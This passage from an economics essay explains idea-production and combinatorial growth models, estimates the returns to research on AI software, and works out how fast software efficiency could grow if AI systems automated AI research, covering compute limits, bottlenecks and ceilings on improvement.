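With lognormal draws, the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, so the logarithm of the frontier grows by 2 percent a year. The growth rate of the frontier therefore doubles every 35 years. The frontier grows much faster with Pareto draws. With β = 2, every two new ingredients double the frontier, and an economy with 100 ingredients adds about four a year, so its frontier about quadruples in a year.

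Lognormal draws would give steady growth if the number of draws grew in proportion to e^((g × t)²), where t is time and g is the growth rate of the frontier. That number grows faster than exponentially but slower than combinatorially.

The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has too thin a tail to produce exponential growth. The frontier rises with the logarithm of N, so it gains the same amount every year and its percentage growth rate declines.

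Jones therefore doesn't need a Pareto tail, but still has to assume something about the distribution. Growth is steady if productivity is normally distributed and explosive if its logarithm is, and we can't infer which to expect from the fact that ideas combine ingredients.

The same method shows how a constant number of researchers could sustain growth, as in Romer's model, if the chance that a draw exceeds x were 1/log x. Setting 1/log Z equal to ε/K gives

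log Z = K / ε

A constant number of researchers adds the same number of draws each year, so log Z rises by a constant amount and Z grows exponentially. But luck now multiplies the growth rate. In the luckiest 5 percent of products, productivity would have grown more than 13 times as fast as in the median product. Productivity differences would therefore widen over time, which is another reason, besides firm sizes, that Jones doubts the economy works this way.

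### The same equation as with Pareto draws

The combinatorial model produces the same idea production function as the Pareto model. With Weibull draws, the frontier grows at 1/b times the growth rate of N. Dividing the equation for new ingredients by N gives that growth rate, so

growth rate of Z = (δ/b) × R^λ × N^(−(1 − φ))

Because Z^b is proportional to N, we can replace N with Z^b, which changes only the constant:

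growth rate of Z = constant × R^λ × Z^(−b(1 − φ))

With Pareto draws and the same allowance for duplicated effort, the equation was

growth rate of Z = constant × R^λ × Z^(−β)

The two are identical if β = b(1 − φ). For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an exponent of 3.1 when λ is 1. Pareto draws with β = 3.1 would produce this exponent, but so would combinations with normally distributed productivity and φ = −0.55, or with exponentially distributed productivity and φ = −2.1. For transistors on a chip, where the exponent is 0.2, normal draws would require φ = 0.9, meaning that existing ingredients make it much easier to add new ones.

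We therefore can't tell the two models apart from data on growth and research effort. As long as N is large, their equations match whether or not growth is steady, so a sudden change in research effort would have the same effect in both. Jones also finds that once N is large, working out how much research would be best for society is the same problem as in a standard semi-endogenous growth model.

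The exponent has a different meaning in the two models. In the Pareto model, it describes only how rare very good ideas are. In the combinatorial model, good ideas can become rapidly harder to find because b is high, even while existing knowledge makes research easier because φ is positive.

### Counting records

The models differ in how many records they predict. The next draw sets a record with a probability of about 1/K in both, so the number of records per year for each product is the growth rate of K. In Kortum's model this rate is constant. When K is 2^N,

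records per year = 0.69 × (yearly increase in N)

and this grows exponentially along with N. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, the number of records per researcher stays the same.

More records are needed each year as N grows because each one raises the frontier by a smaller percentage. With exponential draws, a record raises the frontier by 1 on average. When N is 100 and grows by 4 percent a year, there are about 2.8 records a year, and each raises the frontier, which is 69, by 1.4 percent. When N reaches 200, there are about 5.5 records a year, and each raises the frontier by 0.7 percent. The frontier grows by 4 percent a year in both cases.

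American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. This flat record motivated Kortum's model. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones considers the total more relevant because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. He calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in the total would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which didn't happen.

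Legal changes since about 1980 have affected what people patent, so a patent granted in 2020 may not represent the same amount of progress as one granted in 1980. Jones uses three other data sources to avoid this problem.

He first looks at breakthrough patents, which Bryan Kelly and colleagues identified as those whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Such patents should have been worth filing under both the old rules and the new. Their number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than 20-fold over the whole century. Between 1950 and 2002 it grew by 3.9 percent a year, or 2.0 percent excluding computers and electronics.

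The second source is the number of patents in each of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. Patenting fell in only eight classes, including railways, leather and textile treatments. The average growth rate, weighted by class size, was 3.6 percent a year. Jones also counts academic publications, which grew by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year from 1970 to 2020, depending on the database.

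These figures are evidence against a constant flow of records, but they don't fit the combinatorial model neatly either. The number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, then rose about eightfold by 2002. In the combinatorial model, that rise would have more than tripled productivity growth if the number had been growing by 2 percent a year until 1980. Jones attributes the mismatch to long and variable lags and to measurement problems.

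We could in principle also estimate the shape of the tail from patent counts. In the combinatorial model the number of patents grows at the same rate as N, so dividing patent growth by productivity growth gives b. Kortum's series for American inventors grew by about 1.25 percent a year between 1957 and 1989, while productivity in private business grew by 1.3 percent, so b is about 1, as in an exponential distribution. Using the average growth rate across technology classes, 3.6 percent, gives a b of about 2.8, which means a thinner tail than the normal distribution has, so the estimate depends heavily on which patents one counts.

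Kortum's model can also produce a rising number of patents if the number of products grows. This is less convincing as a full explanation because patenting rose in 121 of the 129 technology classes in Jones's data, not only in new fields. But new products can appear within an old class.

### How much of invention is recombination

Patent data support the idea that inventors combine existing technologies. According to a study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas that Jones cites, the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. Fink and Teimouri (*The mathematical structure of innovation*, 2019) analyzed historical data from three fields and concluded that people make new technologies by combining existing ones rather than from scratch.

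Patent classes are a rough measure of ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, uses a more precise one from chemistry. A drug molecule contains functional groups, standard groups of atoms that govern its properties and that software can identify. Teng studied patented small-molecule allergy drugs. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs were new combinations of functional groups that drug makers had already used, and 13 percent contained a functional group new to the field. Over time, the share of recombinations rose and the share of drugs with new groups fell.

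Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new functional group raised the company's share price more when it patented them, and later patents cited them more often. In the growth model that Teng then fitted to this market, preventing all recombination cuts growth by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero, because new functional groups become harder to find. Subsidies for new groups speed up growth only temporarily, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. These results depend on the model's structure, but the shares of each kind of drug come directly from the data.

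Exponential growth in N is harder to support. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) treats each US patent as a combination of the codes that describe its technologies, and finds that the number of codes has grown linearly rather than exponentially. If N grows linearly, 2^N grows only exponentially, and steady growth again needs a Pareto tail, as in Acemoglu and Azar's model. Teng's finding that new functional groups are becoming rarer also suggests that N is not growing exponentially.

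In Jones's model, however, finished ideas also become ingredients, as semiconductors did for the smartphone. A count of patent codes or functional groups leaves out such ingredients, so it could grow slowly while N grows quickly. But including finished ideas makes N hard to measure, and if we can't measure N, we can't check the assumption that replaces the Pareto tail.

Similar doubts apply to research on recombination in general. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the theory as mathematically well developed but its empirical support as limited and often inconclusive. Studies often judge combinations by their economic value, which results from new ideas but doesn't measure them directly.

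### Testing all the recipes

An economy that goes from 100 ingredients to 101 adds about 10^30 recipes. Jones assumes that researchers learn how productive each one is, and he acknowledges that this raises the question of how they could do so.

If every test takes resources, growth fades. With draws from a standard normal distribution, researchers need an average of six tries to beat a frontier of 1 and more than 3 million to beat a frontier of 5. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that the resources for testing can grow only exponentially, while the number of tests needed for steady growth rises faster. A limit on processing like the one in Weitzman's model would therefore end steady growth from thin-tailed draws. His model avoids this only because its ideas don't have to beat a rising frontier.

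Jones answers that the patent and publication data fit the model's prediction, whatever process researchers use to find good recipes. He also suggests that only good ideas take time to evaluate. Researchers can immediately dismiss a recipe such as chicken ice cream, much as chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching through billions of positions. The number of records per researcher is constant when λ is 1 and φ is 0, so no researcher would have to study a growing number of serious candidates. He also notes that research teams have grown and that the average patent combines more technologies than it used to. Larger teams may be necessary to evaluate larger recipes, which would make φ negative.

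The data are a weak defence, because other models also predict rising numbers of patents. The comparison with chess is better, but it conflicts with the assumption in Jones's model that every recipe is an independent draw. Grandmasters can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values. In the model, knowing that chicken ice cream is bad doesn't help predict whether beef ice cream is bad. If researchers can dismiss recipes without trying them, the productivities of related recipes must be correlated.

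Jones expects his result to hold even if similar recipes are correlated, as long as the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less similar. If every million recipes amounted to a single draw, the effect would be the same as losing about 20 ingredients, and long-run growth would not change.

Stronger correlation could even help. Suppose each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of productivity regardless of what else is in the recipe, and these amounts follow a standard normal distribution. The best recipe then contains every ingredient with a positive effect, and its productivity is about 0.4 × N. The frontier still grows at the same rate as N, and researchers need to test each ingredient only once. Most technologies probably fall between this case and independent draws. Movable type and a press, for example, were worth more together than separately.

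Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model a more pessimistic case, in which researchers become less able to search the possible combinations as the number of combinations grows. Growth then slows but never stops. They doubt that AI could remove this limit permanently, because even a very capable system would eventually face too many combinations to search.

### Shrinking markups

The smaller records also weaken the incentive to do research. In Kortum's model, an inventor's markup equals their technique's lead over the next best one, and with Pareto draws the average percentage lead stays constant.

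With exponential draws that have a mean of 1, the best draw beats the second best by an average of 1, however high the frontier is. The average markup is therefore about 1.4 percent when N is 100 and 0.4 percent when N is 400. As markups fall towards zero, so does the reward for inventing, and Jones expects growth to decline in a market that works this way. Percentage differences in productivity between products would also shrink towards zero, because the random part of the frontier stays the same size while the frontier rises. Kortum's model predicts stable markups and lasting differences between products, which better match actual economies.

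Jones avoids the problem by assuming that a fixed share of people do research, whatever it pays. He also shows that steady growth would be best for society under his assumptions, so the technology allows it. His model does not explain why firms would pay for the research. He suggests that markups and differences between firms may have some source other than the distribution of ideas, and leaves finding one to later work.

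## Estimating the exponent for AI software

The Pareto and combinatorial models lead to the same growth equation, so a forecast for AI software depends on the exponent, not on which model is right. The exponent is 3.1 for the US economy, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures. Most estimates for AI software lie between about 0.5 and 1.3, so the same growth in research brings two to six times as much progress in AI software as in the US economy.

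These estimates come from years when people did most of the research, using a lot of computing power. Studies usually report the returns to software research, r, which is λ/β. Each doubling of cumulative research input doubles software efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. When λ is 1, β is 1/r.

### How fast AI software improves

Researchers measure the efficiency of AI software by the computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If a result took 3,000 chips for a month last year and takes 1,000 chips for a month this year, efficiency has tripled. For example, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5x a year (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

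Matching an old model doesn't capture all the gains from newer methods, so most studies estimate efficiency as a remainder, as economists do with TFP. They measure how much AI systems have improved and subtract the part that extra computing power explains. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models become about 3x as efficient each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x.

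*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale of capability and compares their scores with the computing power used to train them. Ten times as much computing power raises a model's score by about 0.39 units. With computing power held fixed, scores rise by about 0.3 units a year, so a year of software progress raises scores about as much as using 6x the computing power. The yearly rise could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units, equivalent to 1.8x to 20x the computing power. Among the models that got the most out of their computing power, the estimate is about 9x a year, ranging from 3x to 40x.

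The highest recent central estimate, 10x a year, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a figure for the entire stack, meaning every stage of building a model. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This difference in scope doesn't explain the whole gap, because a 2025 estimate that also covers the entire stack is 3.5x.

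*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, raises a different problem, which is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two such improvements, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Over those years the computing power used to train notable models grew about 4x a year, so part of the yearly gain may have come from companies training larger models rather than from researchers continuing to find new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues put progress in pre-training at 2.5x a year for the largest models and 1.5x for small ones.

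### Dividing output growth by input growth

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method relies on the equation, which makes the two rates proportional when efficiency and effort both grow steadily. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with more careful methods and shows how inaccurate it can be.

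Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted gains in its chess rating into gains in efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an r of 0.83, about a third of the shortcut's estimate.

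The shortcut fails because Stockfish had not reached steady growth. With β = 0.48, efficiency growth of 55 percent a year means the research stock was growing by about 26 percent a year. Testing was growing by 23 percent a year, so with λ = 0.39, the flow of useful draws was growing by only 9 percent. A stock can't keep growing faster than the flow that feeds it, so if testing continued to grow at the same rate, Stockfish's efficiency growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. In general, the shortcut overestimates r when progress is slowing down and underestimates it when progress is speeding up.

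Fitting the whole equation requires research effort to vary independently of efficiency, as it did for Stockfish. If both grow exponentially, any β fits the data as long as λ is r times as large. The US data that Bloom and colleagues used are close to this case, with a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and TFP. The annual figures from 1948 to 2014 are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research had no effect on TFP. They conclude that anyone who accepts the 3.1 for the US economy must already believe, on other grounds, that research drives productivity.

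For four other kinds of software, they had only a single average rate of progress for each. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started with possible values of r from 0.03 to 37.5, then worked out which were still plausible given the data.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
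| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

A field can improve slowly and still have a high r. Software for logic problems improved much more slowly than computer vision software, but the number of people working on it also grew slowly, by about 8 percent a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced a large improvement.

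The central estimates of λ in these four fields range from 1.3 to 2.1. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of useful ideas, which is hard to believe when researchers often duplicate each other's work. With one observation per field, though, the data constrain r much more tightly than they do λ or β.

### Language models: papers and budgets

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended this work to language models in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models the highest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on these estimates but stress their uncertainty.

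Papers are a poor measure of research on language models, because much of the work happens inside companies that don't publish it. It also takes a lot of computing power. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. They expressed growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 a year means that a quantity triples:

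- spending on computing grew by 1.3 a year, or 3.7x
- staff grew by 0.85 a year, or 2.3x
- software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, or 3x

To combine computing and staff into one measure of research effort, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how much each contributes. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on computing achieves as much as the last dollar it spends on salaries. In that case, if an input takes two thirds of the budget, using 1 percent more of it raises research effort by two thirds of a percent. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing's share was 59 percent. With equity and other adjustments, the share could be 75 percent, so they used 67 percent.

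growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

With λ = 1, β is about 1.05. Cunningham and colleagues reach nearly the same answer with newer input figures. They assume that staff, computing and efficiency all triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. They leave out the computing power that AI coding agents use, because companies don't publish it. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to such agents grew 100-fold in six months, so this omission matters more for estimates from 2026 onwards.

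The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. In the table, research effort always grows by 1.15 a year and only the growth of efficiency varies.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | r | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 2.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
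| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, 2026 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Errors in measuring research effort could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Companies build on university research. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision. If universities supplied a third of the relevant effort and their effort grew by only 0.4 a year, total effort would have grown by 0.9 a year and r would be 1.22 instead of 0.96. But computing power also gets cheaper. If its price fell by 30 percent a year, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending, and r would be 0.79.

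Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software efficiency grew at a constant rate, because they had only an average rate. They suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have sped up that growth. If so, dividing the growth rates underestimates r, which is the opposite of the problem with Stockfish.

### What an exponent below 1 means

If AI software becomes 6x as efficient each year, β is 0.64 when λ is 1. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean. With β = 0.64, 23 percent of draws exceed 10, 5.2 percent exceed 100 and 1.2 percent exceed 1,000. Each threshold is 10 times the last, but draws above it are only 4.4 times as rare, so very large draws contribute more to the mean than moderate ones, and the mean of a sample keeps rising as the sample grows.

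The formula for the frontier's growth rate from Kortum's model still works, because it depends on logarithms, and the average logarithm of a draw is finite, at 1/β, or 1.56. Half of all draws are still below 3. But the expected level of the frontier is infinite, so a forecast has to use the median or the average logarithm. The same applies at β = 1.05, where the average draw is 21 although the median is only 1.9. A small revision to the data could make that average infinite without changing the growth forecast much.

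Taken literally, β = 0.64 would also mean that 64 percent of all records at least double the efficiency of AI software. As with transistors, the progress more plausibly comes from several searches whose gains multiply. If there are ten searches (for model designs, training methods, data and so on) and effort grows equally fast in each, an exponent of 6.4 per search is enough to produce a combined gain of 6x a year. The average draw in each search is then finite, and only about 1 percent of records at least double the efficiency of their component.

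### If research effort stopped growing

Research effort on AI can't keep tripling for long if people have to supply it. A company with 1,000 researchers that grew by 2.3x a year would employ about 4 million after ten years. Budgets also can't grow faster than the economy forever.

Suppose research effort has been growing by 1.15 a year for long enough that the research stock grows at the same rate, and then effort stays constant. The stock now grows by the same amount every year, 1.15 times its size at the moment effort levelled off. After t years it is 1 + 1.15t times as large, and efficiency has risen by a factor of

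(1 + 1.15 × t)^(1/β)

With β = 1.05, efficiency rises 2.1x in the first year, 1.5x in the second and 1.2x in the fifth. These figures are calculated from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, but Ho and Whitfill did not publish them as a forecast. The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Total after 5 years | Total if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
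| 3x a year before, β = 1.05, λ = 1 | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.2x | 6.2x | about 240x |
| 6x a year before, β = 0.64, λ = 1 | 3.3x | 1.9x | 1.3x | 20x | about 7,800x |
| 3x a year before, β = 0.52, λ = 0.5 | 2.4x | 1.8x | 1.4x | 13x | about 240x |

If research effort stopped growing, the stock of AI software research would double in about ten months, and efficiency would then be growing half as fast as before. For chips, the research stock would have taken about 14 years to double. Because AI software research has grown so quickly, most of it is recent, so progress depends more on continued growth in effort than it does in an older field.

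The last row of the table has the same r as the first but a gentler slowdown. With λ at 0.5, the stock of useful draws was growing at a rate of only 0.58 a year before effort levelled off, and it takes about 21 months to double after that.

In the table's first case, efficiency rises by roughly the same amount each year, which is slightly more than its level when effort levelled off. If effort instead kept growing by 10 percent a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 10 percent a year.

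With Ho and Whitfill's weights, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3x a year if staff levelled off while spending on computing kept growing at its old pace, and only about 1.3x a year if computing levelled off while staff kept growing. These estimates assume the weights stay the same as the mix of staff and computing changes. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

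Software progress could also slow more than these calculations suggest if companies stop increasing the size of their training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power used in training. Beyond that limit, new improvements would bring no benefit until companies trained larger models. We can't tell from past data how important this effect is, because research effort and the size of training runs grew together.

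### Whether the tail is Pareto

A low exponent doesn't show that ideas for AI software come from a Pareto distribution. In Jones's combinatorial model, exponentially distributed draws would give the same exponent of 1.05 if φ were about −0.05, a value at which existing ingredients barely help or hinder the addition of new ones. Normally distributed draws would give the same exponent if φ were 0.48.

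A single search from an unchanging exponential distribution is hard to reconcile with the data. When the natural log of the research stock rises by 1.15 a year, the frontier rises by 1.15 times the average draw each year, so it can't triple every year. Several searches whose gains multiply could match the data much more closely. If there are ten, and the frontier in each stands at 10 times the average draw, each component would improve by about 11.5 percent in the first year, and efficiency would about triple. Three years later, efficiency would be growing about 2.3x a year.

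That slowdown would be hard to see in existing data, because the range for the 2024 estimate alone runs from 2x to 6x a year. A rising exponent would be a sign of a thin tail, but detecting one would take a consistent measure of efficiency over many years, along with records of research effort. Published estimates have risen from 3x to 10x a year since 2024, but they cover different stages of training and use different methods, so the rise doesn't rule out a slowdown.

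## What the models predict when AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over research on AI software, research effort no longer depends on hiring. A company that makes its software more efficient can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software further.

### When progress feeds back into research

With people doing the research, the equation for AI software is

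growth rate of Z = constant × R^λ × Z^(−β)

where Z is software efficiency and R is research effort. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to Z. Putting Z in place of R gives

growth rate of Z = constant × Z^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and progress slows down. At r = 1, software improves at a constant rate, as technology does in Romer's model.

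The growth rate changes gradually when r is close to 1. For example, suppose λ = 1 and efficiency rises tenfold. If r = 1.2 (β = 0.83), the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.17, or about 1.5. If r = 0.8 (β = 1.25), it falls to 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, of what it was. The table starts every case at the moment AI takes over the research, with efficiency growing 3x a year and λ = 1.

| Time since AI took over | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
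|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6x | 3.0x | 3.4x |
| 2 years | 5.8x | 9.0x | 15x |
| 4 years | 19x | 81x | 2,700x |

The formula for r = 1.2 reaches infinity after five and a half years. No technology can do that, so some limit that the equation omits must slow growth before then. Writers on AI call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. Feedback also matters when r is below 1. At r = 0.8, efficiency would rise 19x in four years if the number of AI researchers grew with it, but only 4.5x if research effort stayed constant.

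In the first year, the three cases differ by less than the uncertainty in measuring software progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, but the compounding can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1.

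A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, shows how this can happen. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. If the next doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, even though the number of AI systems doubles each time. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. The definition of r gives 0.63 for the slowing case and 1.7 for the accelerating one.

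Forethought also considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. Progress starts fast because millions of AI researchers replace a much smaller number of people, which sharply increases research effort. Such a jump speeds up progress whatever r is, and r determines how the pace changes afterwards.

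### Better ideas or more ideas

The equation above counts AI researchers and ignores how good they are. With Pareto draws we can convert one into the other. If every draw becomes m times as good, the chance that a draw exceeds some high level x is the chance that an old draw would have exceeded x/m:

(x/m)^(−β) = m^β × x^(−β)

Making every draw m times better has the same effect as making m^β times as many draws. Doubling the quality of every idea is equivalent to drawing 2.1 times as many ideas if β = 1.05, 1.6 times as many if β = 0.64, and 147 times as many if β = 7.2, the figure for corn seed. Extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so getting the same effect by adding researchers takes m^(β/λ), or m^(1/r), times as many of them.

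More AI researchers are therefore a good substitute for smarter ones in a field with a low exponent, as AI software is estimated to be. They are a poor substitute in a field like corn breeding, and a very poor one if the tail is thin. If ideas are drawn from an exponential distribution, for example, doubling the average draw doubles the frontier, but doubling it through more draws requires squaring their number. Researchers who had tried a million ideas would need to try a trillion in total.

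Smarter AI also lowers the r needed for progress to accelerate. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and makes their ideas 15 percent better. The better ideas then offset a fifth of the rise in difficulty, so progress accelerates if r is above 0.8 instead of 1. If ideas improved in full proportion to the software, as in Howitt's variant, progress would accelerate at any r.

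Nobody has measured how much better an AI system's research ideas become as it improves. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates this indirectly. A company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply between one and two doublings. If the figure is two, R rises with Z squared, and the threshold for r falls to 0.5.

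### Experiments need computing power

Research effort also includes the chips that run experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate a weight of two thirds for chips and one third for staff. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 percent. R then rises with Z^(1/3), and progress accelerates only if r/3 is above 1.

On current estimates, r/3 is below 1, so progress would slow. Even the highest recent figure for software progress, 10x a year, gives an r of 2.0 and an r/3 of 0.67. With λ = 1, the growth rate would then fall to 68 percent of its initial value after a tenfold gain in efficiency. With r = 0.96, it would fall to 20 percent. These figures include only the effect of efficiency on the number of AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings in their number, the relevant figure is 2r/3,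 and progress accelerates if r is above 1.5. Only the estimates based on software progress of 6x and 10x a year meet that condition.

More efficient software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought points out that if better algorithms let researchers train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to efficiency, computing power stops being a constraint and the threshold for r returns to 1. If it rises only with the square root of efficiency, the threshold is 1.5.

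The growth models' prediction depends on which experiments researchers need. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But the most important experiments may be as large as the biggest training runs, and more efficient software doesn't let a fixed set of chips run more experiments of that size.

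Researchers seem to think that computing power matters less than the budget shares suggest. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, which Forethought cites, they said that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 percent. With a weight of two thirds on computing power and λ = 1, progress would slow by 78 percent. Their answer implies a weight of about 0.22, although a lower λ would explain part of the difference. They were guessing about a cut that none of them has experienced, while budget shares reflect what companies choose to pay for.

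Both calculations assume that enough AI researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) drops this assumption. It models research as many tasks, with progress depending on an average that gives the most weight to the weakest tasks. At the parameter value Jones considers typical, this average is the harmonic mean, which also describes how the slowest parts of a computer program limit its overall speed. Estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields support this value, but they come from differences between people on teams, not from machines.

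In this model, unlimited ability at some tasks brings a limited gain. If tasks that AI can't do take half of a research budget, perfect AI on the rest leaves half as much to do and doubles the money for each remaining task, so progress is 4x as fast. If machines account for a third of spending at the start, the results are:

| What AI does perfectly | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44x |
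| All of the tasks that machines already do | 2.25x |
| Those and a quarter of the tasks people do | 4x |
| Those and 90 percent of the tasks people do | 225x |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now. The share of tasks AI does also limits the feedback from better AI to faster research. Once AI is very good at its share, running more of it adds almost nothing, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. Acceleration can continue only while AI keeps taking over new tasks.

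Benjamin Jones suggests that software design could be an exception, because thinking makes up nearly all of the work. This is truer of writing code than of AI research, where companies spend more on computing power than on salaries.

### Limits on working in parallel

At a given r, λ affects how quickly progress accelerates, but not whether it does. At r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate 1.2x instead of 1.5x.

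A constant λ is a reasonable approximation when the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but it works less well for a sudden thousandfold jump. For any λ above zero, the model implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can only follow others. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects blog, makes the related prediction that adding AI agents and computing power will bring more and more repetition and waste, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

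Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative equation in which the yearly gain depends on both research effort and the current level of software, so a shortage of either holds back the gain. More researchers still speed up progress, but there is a limit to how fast software of a given quality can improve, however many researchers work on it. A huge research effort would then give very fast exponential growth instead of an instant jump. The limit is hard to estimate because that would require data on research efforts far larger, relative to the state of the software, than any so far.

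Training a new model also takes time, often months for the largest systems. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30x as efficient, a company could train a model with 10x as much effective computing power in a third of the time. If every generation takes less time to train than the last, training time delays an acceleration but doesn't prevent it. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models.

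### Ceilings and thin tails

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement remains by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a human brain performs 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime, and that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would then mean a 10,000-fold gain. They add another factor of between 10^4 and 10^10 for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and learning rules that a brain can't use. After allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, they get a total factor of 10^6 to 10^16. This range is mostly guesswork. The GPT-2 record discussed earlier, one of the longest that researchers have measured, shows a gain of less than 10^3.

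Forethought's model lowers r by the same amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at the ceiling, so the ceiling slows progress from the start. If ideas come from a Pareto distribution that stops at some maximum, the ceiling has little effect until the frontier gets close to it. With β = 1, the average gain per draw is 6 percent lower than without a ceiling when the frontier is at a hundredth of the maximum, 33 percent lower at a tenth, and 85 percent lower at half. If the ceiling is a factor of 10^11 away, researchers would notice almost no effect during the first nine factors of ten, so past progress can't show how close such a ceiling is.

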